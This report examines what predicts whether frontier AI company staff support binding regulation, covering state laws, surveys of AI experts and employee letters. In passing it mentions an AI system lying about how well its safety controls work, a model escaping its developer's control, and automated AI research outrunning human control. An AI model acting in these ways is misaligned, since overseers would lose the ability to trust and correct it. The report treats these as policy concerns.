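# What predicts whether staff at frontier AI companies support binding regulation of their employers

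## Who are the staff in question, and what counts as binding outside regulation?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Until recently these companies largely regulated themselves, through safety policies that they wrote and could change. Since 2025 several US states have passed laws that bind them, members of Congress have drafted more, and some of the companies' staff have begun to take positions in public. Binding external regulation means rules from outside the company that a government can legally enforce against it.

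It is unclear which employees at frontier AI companies want binding rules and how they differ from colleagues who do not. The obvious possible predictors are a person's employer, team, rank, shareholdings, skills, job security and beliefs about AI. No known survey has measured both these characteristics and support for binding rules among staff at these companies. The available evidence comes from surveys that address the question indirectly, from letters and political donations, and from studies of comparable workers elsewhere.

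### The workforce

Anthropic's headcount is the most certain, because the company had to disclose it before selling shares to the public. It rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so more than four in five of the present staff joined in those 21 months. OpenAI's size is much less certain. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the whole company at 4,000, while more than 10,000 people on LinkedIn name it as their employer. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams sit inside far larger corporations, so any count depends on which employees are included. A reasonable but rough guess for all five companies together is the low tens of thousands.

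Many staff at frontier AI companies do not build models. At Anthropic, the technical share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises a report by the company's own institute. The technical staff are also becoming more senior, with junior people falling from 27% of technical hires to 9%. OpenAI's London office has sales, marketing and government-affairs teams alongside its researchers. A finding about "AI researchers" may therefore leave out nearly half of a company's staff, and people who sell the product may heavily influence a finding about "AI company staff".

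Legislators have reason to care what these staff think because staff see unreleased models and internal incidents long before regulators do. California's lawmakers relied on that early access when they wrote whistleblower protections into their AI law. Staff opinion can also strengthen or weaken the case a company's lobbyists make to a committee. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of a watchdog group who called their agreement a warning worth attention.

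Employers care about these staff because they are expensive and can leave. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has complained that Meta offered his employees bonuses of $100 million. In October 2026 one of OpenAI's safety managers resigned and called the internal culture "broken".

### Five steps from promise to prohibition

Rules differ in how much choice they leave the company, and voluntary commitments leave the most. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These protocols may prove demanding, but no law obliged OpenAI to adopt them.

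A disclosure duty is the next step up. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets redacted, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, says developers must report it if routine tests show an AI system lying about how well its safety controls work and the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. The press release says the European Union's AI Act also requires companies to disclose safety plans, but privately, to a government agency.

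New York's RAISE Act is also mostly a disclosure law, but with tighter deadlines. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it requires incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that, before the act took effect, the legislature cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million. The new maximum for a first violation is about a third of what the average OpenAI employee in Britain received in 2025. Even among laws that mostly require disclosure, "binding"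 rules can put very different amounts of pressure on companies.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements for safety frameworks, which is a narrower job than certifying that a model is safe. California's SB 1047, a stronger bill, would have required the largest developers to undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened the expert group whose recommendations informed SB 53.

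Approval before release means that a model stays off the market until someone outside the company agrees to its release. No US statute requires this. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

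Under a power to halt, a developer can release a model unless the government objects. The US government has already used such a power, but it had to use export controls, which come from another field of law. It applied them to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and access to the models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that includes a similar power.

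The conditions on such a power matter as much as its existence. Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, before using it, that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An employee could support that power while expecting that no one would ever use it. Halting a release also differs from halting the training of the next model, and the employees who signed in July were worried about the pace of development.

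The table shows the status of each example at the start of December 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) give the dates for the three state laws.

| Step | Example | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | OpenAI's embedded assessors | First phase announced 16 November 2026 |
| Disclosure duty | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
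| Disclosure duty | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure duty | EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Mandatory independent audit | Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Mandatory independent audit | California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Approval before release | Hassabis's standards body | Proposal |
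| Power to halt | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Before the House; under revision |

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law on 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the debate over one. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, may go ahead with a revised version without her Republican partner.

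### Why "supports regulation" has no single meaning

An engineer may think SB 53 is sensible but a licensing agency would be disastrous. Researchers would correctly count that engineer as a supporter of regulation if they asked only whether AI companies need more of it, and as an opponent if they asked about licensing.

Someone who accepts one of the five steps need not accept all the lower ones. They could favour a narrow emergency power to stop a dangerous model, because they expect the government to use it rarely, but dislike yearly audits, because these take up staff time whether or not anything is wrong. A survey would have to ask about each step separately to find out whether staff at these companies who accept a higher step also accept the lower ones.

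Several federal bills complicate the question because they would override state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws survive. An employee's support for the first version therefore doesn't show whether they wanted a federal power to halt models or wanted to be rid of state laws like the one in Illinois.

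It also matters whether a rule binds a company's competitors. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, and Nolan reports that the companies want any slowdown to bind all of them at once, under the same rules. An employee can therefore oppose restraint by their employer alone but support a law that imposes the same restraint on every company.

### Words, acts and causes

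A stated position is what a person says in a survey or an interview, where answering carries little risk. A revealed position is what a person's actions suggest they want when those actions involve sacrifice or risk, such as signing a letter, donating money or resigning. These actions are harder to fake than survey answers but also harder to interpret. A person can resign over regulation, a quarrel with a manager and a better offer, all at once. Even signing a clearly worded statement may mean less than it seems to. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who spoke with many of the July signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The personal risk also varies by workplace. Anthropic's chief executive signed the July statement himself, which presumably made signing easier for his employees.

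A characteristic can predict support without causing it. If safety researchers backed audits more often than salespeople did, team would be a useful predictor. But moving a salesperson into safety research might not change their opinion, because people who worry about AI tend to seek out that work. This is an example of sorting, in which people with certain views choose, or are chosen by, certain employers and teams. Shareholdings raise the same problem. People who joined Anthropic when it was small probably hold the most valuable options, but they may also have joined for different reasons from the thousands who came later. If they favoured regulation more than newcomers did, that would not show that owning shares makes people favour it.

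### One employee's choice as a sum

A simple model helps to keep the possible causes apart. An employee who considers a proposed rule can ask what its passage would do to the value of their shares (V), to their pay and job prospects (J), and to the risks they think AI poses (R), where a positive R means less danger. For a private opinion that is enough: the employee favours the rule if V + J + R is above zero. A public act brings in a fourth term, the personal cost of speaking out (C), and also the probability (p) that this one act changes the outcome. The employee gains from speaking if

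p × (V + J + R) − C > 0.

All four terms can be positive or negative. Regulation might delay products and lower the value of the shares. It might instead raise their value, because large companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires and smaller rivals do not, an advantage that critics quoted by Axios fear. Job prospects could worsen for a product team whose launch has to wait, and improve for people who write safety evaluations or deal with regulators. The risk term is positive for someone who thinks the rule would prevent a disaster, and negative for someone who expects it to let a less careful developer take the lead or to hold back useful medicine.

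Employees who speak out normally risk losing a promotion or their job, but they benefit if their boss agrees or their colleagues admire them for it. SB 53 protects employees who reveal evidence of critical risk or of violations of the act, but not those who only give an opinion about a bill.

A hypothetical example shows how unequal the two financial risks of signing can be. Suppose an Anthropic employee has 100,000 options at $2.89, the average exercise price in the company's filing. At the $25.91 a share paid in its April 2026 tender offer, those options were worth about $2.3 million before tax. If a bill would lower the share price by a tenth, its passage would cost this employee roughly $259,000. But if one signature raises the bill's chances by one in a thousand, the expected loss from signing is $259. A 1% chance that signing leads to dismissal and the loss of half the options adds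 an expected loss of about $11,500, more than forty times as much. On these numbers, the employee could easily oppose the bill in private because of the shares, but the decision to sign would depend far more on how safe the job is.

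## What have AI company staff told surveys about regulation?

Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey asking frontier AI company staff about a particular bill. The closest surveys asked what companies should do, whom respondents trust, or how much AI worries them. Company staff who specialise in AI safety and governance readily accept demanding standards, and AI experts in general worry more about too little regulation than too much. Opinion is divided on particular restrictions.

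### Two surveys designed for company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. It runs an anonymous survey that it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Microsoft's AI division can take part. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten.

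In its survey, AIWI asks which concerns staff know about, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate the concerns they receive, and which channels exist for disclosure. It does not list support for laws as a topic, so an OpenAI engineer's answers probably would not show whether they supported California's SB 53.

AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published it yet. The results would mostly be evidence about the personal downsides of speaking out, the term C in the model of one employee's choice. If staff at one company saw many more barriers than staff at another, few signatures from the first company would be weak evidence of what its staff privately think. However, AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies, and respondents need not name their employer. AIWI also organises opposition to federal laws that would override state AI laws, so employees who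 want those state laws gone may be less likely to respond.

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes surveying researchers on when they would stop work on more capable models for some months, provided enough colleagues at rival companies promised to do the same. If there was enough interest, a public pledge would follow. The answers could distinguish researchers who reject any slowdown from those who only refuse to slow down alone, but they wouldn't show whether either group wants a regulator to impose one.

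The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on, but there is no sign that anyone has. One obstacle is that a survey has to confirm that respondents work where they claim, and the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. AIWI tries to avoid this problem by asking trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The pledge's public tallies would replace company names with labels such as "Org. A", so outsiders could not compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Both plans protect respondents partly by hiding or omitting their employer, which is among the facts that a study of support for regulation most needs.

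### What companies should do, according to their own experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey that includes answers from company staff. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The company group covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

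Company respondents agreed most strongly, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Moving about four in ten of the academics' answers up one step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", would close the gap between academia and companies.

The company group did not score lowest, which suggests that staff were not simply trying to spare their employers trouble and expense. But the company respondents were not typical employees. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, which excluded most of the engineers who ship products and nearly all sales staff. Some of the statements also described things that companies already did or had announced, which made them easier for staff to agree with.

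The statistical evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues report a probability below 0.001 that a difference this large would arise by chance. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every answer in one group with every answer in the other and counts how often the first is higher. With one answer per person, the 51 respondents could form at most 25 × 26 = 650 pairs, so the count could not exceed 650. The reported count for companies against academia is 325,295, so Schuett and colleagues must have treated individual ratings as separate observations. There were 2,285 ratings, about 45 per person. Forty-five ratings from one person contain much less information than single ratings from 45 people, so the correct probability is probably well above 0.001.

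Of the 51 respondents, 98% agreed that labs should have third parties audit their models, so at most one company respondent did not agree. Respondents were less supportive of telling a government body before deploying a model. That practice was among the five lowest-rated, but its rating of 0.9 was still close to "somewhat agree". The lowest-rated practice, at 0.4, was notifying other labs. The most disagreement, 16.2%, was over whether labs should avoid sudden jumps in capabilities, one of the few statements that might slow the pace of development.

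No single practice showed a significant difference between sectors, but this is poor evidence that the sectors agree. The groups were small, and testing so many statements at once required a very strict significance threshold, so the tests could easily have missed a real disagreement about notifying governments.

Supporting audits as good practice also differs from supporting a law that requires them, such as Illinois's SB 315. A researcher could strongly agree that labs should have their models audited but want the company to decide how often and what the auditor sees. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, because respondents didn't have to endorse a particular way of implementing each practice. They describe a path on which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into law. They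 intended their survey mainly to help best practices emerge.

### Company researchers on red lines

Company staff discussed government action more directly in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The interviewers invited 182 people and spoke to 25 of them (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

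The interviews were about AI that takes over the work of AI researchers and so speeds up its own improvement. The interviewers asked whether this called for any "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. They also had an optional question about an international treaty banning AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves.

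Participants were split on red lines. One researcher at a frontier company expected it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Another worried that a threshold chosen now might block progress that later turned out to be harmless, and wanted rules that could change with the technology. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least easy to see. Even supporters saw practical problems, because a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, can stop tracking the danger it is supposed to mark, while a vague one is hard to enforce.

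Some of the people who disliked red lines wanted other binding rules. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Their most common proposals included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, which would be a disclosure duty like those in California and New York. A survey only about red lines would have wrongly counted supporters of this duty as opponents of regulation. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but the results section gives a count only for these five.

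Twenty of the 25 participants placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a sensible way to address it. A red line also does not have to be a law, because the definition allows the response to come from developers alone.

Seven current employees are too few to estimate opinion at the companies. If five of the seven had favoured red lines, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share among all such staff would run from 29% to 96%. This interval assumes a random sample, but Field and colleagues recruited people through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops and personal contacts, some made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. All eleven current and former company participants were research scientists, so the interviews included no sales staff, lawyers or executives. The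 team used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to sort the transcripts into positions, and did not calculate how closely different human readers would have agreed.

The interviews provide better evidence of what staff can safely discuss. Participants at the companies reported regular conversations about self-improving AI. One said that leaders themselves raised worries about it and encouraged staff to think about them. Another contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding if they brought the subject up. In 2025, some researchers could apparently voice such worries at work without much risk. The published questions did not cover whether researchers could safely call for a law.

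### AI researchers in general

Larger surveys cover the wider AI profession and do not separate frontier company staff from everyone else. The one with the clearest question about regulation is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences on topics from technical research to policy and ethics.

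Pew asked AI experts whether they worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI or that it would go too far. "Not far enough" was chosen by 56%, and another 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about excessive regulation. This is the strongest sign that AI experts generally want regulation, but the question did not mention a specific rule. Experts could have chosen "not far enough" because they wanted privacy laws, because they wanted the government to have the power to halt a model, or because they thought a modest law was needed and expected Congress to pass nothing.

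The 56% covers all the experts together, but Pew's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares experts by employer type on a related question, whether US companies can be relied on to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 53% of all the experts had little or no confidence in that ability.

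Industry experts therefore trusted companies more than academics did, without trusting the government noticeably less. If people want outside rules mainly because they distrust the companies, then company staff should want them less than academics do. This prediction extrapolates from a much broader group, since "private companies" in Pew's survey could mean anything from OpenAI to a small start-up. It also seems to conflict with Schuett and colleagues' finding that company respondents were keener on safety practices than academics were. Both findings can be true, since people may think their company should do a great deal and also believe it will do so unprompted, in which case they might see little need for a law.

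By the usual calculation, a survey of frontier company staff would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, between 60% and 39%. Comparing safety researchers with salespeople, for example, would take about 170 responses. At the 14% acceptance rate that Field and colleagues had, getting that many would mean inviting more than 1,200 people, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's workforce. Detecting smaller differences or comparing several teams would take many more responses.

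Opinion among the experts also differed by gender. Pew found that 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier survey in which men tended to rate the problems of governing AI as less important than women did. Neither result shows that women are more willing to support a particular law, but a study of company staff that ignored gender could mistake the effect of gender for that of team or rank.

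Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at either of two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 and received at least partial answers from 524 (17%) between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Respondents rated how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years. Most problems scored around 2.5 out of 3. But the question didn't separate companies from governments, so respondents who wanted firms to regulate themselves could give the same high ratings as those who wanted new laws.

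Respondents rated how much they trusted different organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while independent scientific organisations scored above 2. The US government received relatively little trust. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than the other technology companies on the list. A researcher with these opinions might welcome an international scientific body with real powers and still oppose an American licensing agency, so it matters who would enforce a rule as well as what it would require.

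A majority also supported some checks on their own work. About 59% favoured pre-publication review of research with some chance of causing harm, although research institutions would do the reviewing, not the state. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and a quarter said they would speak out in public. Respondents might not do what they said they would. The answers also date from 2019, when OpenAI had only just created its profit-making arm and none of these companies sold a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

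In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found that 73% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* reports that the figure for AI-enabled disinformation was 86%. These figures don't show whether respondents thought a law would reduce either harm.

### When the question names a government rule

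For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked about government regulation, but only of AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel things, including pleasure or pain, from a single point of view. Among the researchers, 41% thought governments should regulate such systems immediately and 40% were against. Among the public, 66% were in favour.

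These figures do not measure opinion about regulating AI in general. The median researcher put the chance that any such system already existed at 1%, and it is reasonable to oppose urgent rules for something that probably does not exist. Most researchers (78%) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems, but 66% opposed an outright ban. The same group would look strongly in favour of regulation, strongly against it or evenly split, depending on which answer a reader picked.

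In the same survey, 41% of the researchers wanted immediate regulation, while 68% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. Each person saw a random half of the statements, so roughly 290 researchers answered each one, and sampling error alone cannot explain a gap of 27 percentage points. The wording might explain part of it, because the statement about safeguards did not specify which risks they should prevent. Still, many researchers seem to have wanted companies to act without wanting the government to step in yet. If frontier company staff resemble them, asking them about good practice would greatly overstate their support for binding rules.

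Researchers collected all these results before SB 53 took effect, so no respondent had worked under it. Most of Anthropic's current employees joined after the 2019, 2023 and 2024 surveys. The table lists the studies that covered rules, safety practices or speaking up. Their published comparisons do not cover shareholdings, job security or how easily respondents could find work elsewhere.

| Study | Who was asked | Was the rule binding? | Characteristics recorded or compared |
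|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI survey, results awaited | Staff of six AI companies | No rule among the listed topics | Employer, if the respondent gives it |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 experts, some at AI companies | No: what companies should do | Sector, gender |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 researchers, 7 at frontier companies | Unclear: response by developers or governments | Type of employer, role |
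| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 1,013 US AI experts | Yes, but no particular rule | Sector, gender, race and ethnicity |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 machine learning researchers | No: trust, priorities and review by institutions | Type of workplace, gender, country of first degree, citations |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults | Yes, for AI with subjective experience only | Researcher or member of the public |

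## What have staff been willing to sign in public?

In September 2024, more than 110 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement supporting California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The statement is the closest thing to a direct test of whether staff will publicly support binding regulation of their employers, because the bill would have bound those companies and several of them opposed it.

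Staff also signed four other prominent letters between 2024 and 2026. Only one supported a law, and its two signers had already left their company.

| Letter | Who signed | Request | Did it back a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff | Companies should let staff speak about risks | No |
| Letter on SB 1047, August 2024 | 2 former OpenAI employees | California should enact the bill | Yes |
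| Statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | More than 110 current and former staff | California should enact the bill | Yes |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | About 200 Google and OpenAI staff at first, later nearly 1,000 | Employers should refuse two military uses of AI | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 staff of AI companies at launch, later 1,324 | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI | No |

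### Thirteen people who wanted to be free to speak

In June 2024, a small group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop silencing their critics. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that the companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It also argued that governments could not yet hold the companies to account, so that responsibility fell largely to staff, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

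The group made four requests. Companies should not forbid criticism of how they handle risks, or punish it by withholding shares that staff have already earned. They should give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should tolerate open criticism as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after the other routes have failed.

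A company could have granted all four requests without any new law. The signers only complained about a lack of government oversight, though The Decoder summarised the letter as a call for more of it. Both people who wanted a licensing agency and people who only wanted to criticise a product launch without losing their shares could have signed.

Eight of the letter's 13 signers had already left the companies they were criticising. Of the five current employees, four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The letter does not explain how anyone checked where the anonymous signers worked.

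The OpenAI employees had good reason to be careful. OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned, and it retreated only after a public outcry, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. The Decoder reported that the company had also set up an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on that committee, so it was not the independent body the signers wanted.

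### A bill that would have bound their employers

Two of the signers went further that summer in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), urging California's governor and legislative leaders to enact SB 1047, which OpenAI was lobbying against. They argued that AI companies had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping those promises and hold them accountable if they broke them.

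Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered OpenAI's objections to the bill. OpenAI preferred federal action, but the two pointed out that congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. They called the fear that developers would leave California "contrived", since the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. They added that OpenAI had also threatened to leave the EU over its AI Act and had not left.

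Saunders and Kokotajlo clearly supported binding regulation, but they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. People who leave for that reason are likely to want more outside control than the colleagues who stay. The two also no longer had jobs at the company to lose.

People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI signed the September 2024 statement supporting California's AI bill, SB 1047. They wrote that powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Tech.co counted 113 signers, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120. When Newsom vetoed the bill, its sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action)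 claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that more than 120 employees had supported it.

Thirty-seven signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, according to a count by the San Francisco Standard, a local newspaper, quoted in Tech.co: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The newspaper's count is the only source for this breakdown, but other sources confirm the companies' positions. Axios reported OpenAI's opposition at the time, and Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) names all three companies as opponents. Accountable Tech campaigned for the bill and is not neutral, but it had little to gain by inventing opponents.

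The 37 were just under a third of all signers, so most of the group were not rebelling against their employers. Some of the others had left the companies concerned, and some worked at Anthropic, which had concluded that the amended bill was good on balance despite some remaining worries. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed. Anthropic and xAI employees risked much less by signing than OpenAI employees did. The 37 may be an undercount, because Tech.co also mentions anonymous signers, some of whom may have worked for the bill's opponents.

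Even from this statement, we can't tell which parts of SB 1047 each signer wanted. Besides the audits and the shutdown requirement, the bill included safety testing and protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who cared mainly about whistleblowers could have signed despite doubts about the audits. Neither Axios nor Tech.co describes how the organisers checked that signers worked where they claimed, a check that matters most for the anonymous signers.

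Staff who publicly opposed SB 1047 are harder to find. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticised the bill in public, but there seems to be no list of frontier company employees against it. The petition *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto the bill and collected names through an online form, but it was not presented as a letter from AI company staff. The lack of an opposing staff letter is weak evidence that staff favoured the bill, because an OpenAI engineer who disliked it had little reason to organise one when the company's lobbyists were already arguing against it.

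### Limits on AI and resistance to the government

In February 2026, the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of both companies to also refuse. The signers argued that the department was exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this tactic could work only while the companies didn't know their rivals' positions. By signing, staff were trying to supply that information.

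The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified every signature and let signers stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The article reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google and about half of them named, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. It was nearly 900 in a March report by Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at nearly a thousand.

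The letter asked leaders to "continue to refuse", so at first its signers may have thought they were strengthening their employers' position. But the companies moved away from refusing. By May, Google had a deal with the Pentagon, and about a thousand people had signed a letter to its management opposing military use, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026). At OpenAI, the head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left because of the controversy.

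These signers wanted limits on AI, but they wanted their employers to set them and to resist a government demand. A study that counted every staff letter calling for caution as support for regulation would misclassify theirs. Some signers may also favour a law against the two uses. Others may have become warier of government power, especially after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing, and could reasonably hesitate to give the same government the power to halt models.

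The number of signatures also depends on how easily staff can reach one another. According to an account quoted in Fortune's May article, Google responded to earlier protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google letter may therefore have few names partly because it has become harder to circulate one.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

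By far the largest of the five letters appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

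That request is several steps away from a rule. The government would support an effort to develop tools that someone might or might not use later. "Governance tools" could mean a law with a power to halt training, or a voluntary scheme in which companies verify each other's promises. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote beside her signature that building the capacity "is not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it".

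Much of the coverage made the letter's request sound stronger than it was. Washenko's (2026) headline, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, described a request that the letter does not contain. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, though the letter did not ask for a slowdown at the time. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, linked the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but the letter does not mention any bill.

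Signers could add public comments, and 70 had done so by the evening of the launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list and the comments. The comments show how differently signers understood the same words. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted "binding regulatory oversight" immediately. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more transparency about training and internal use of models. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

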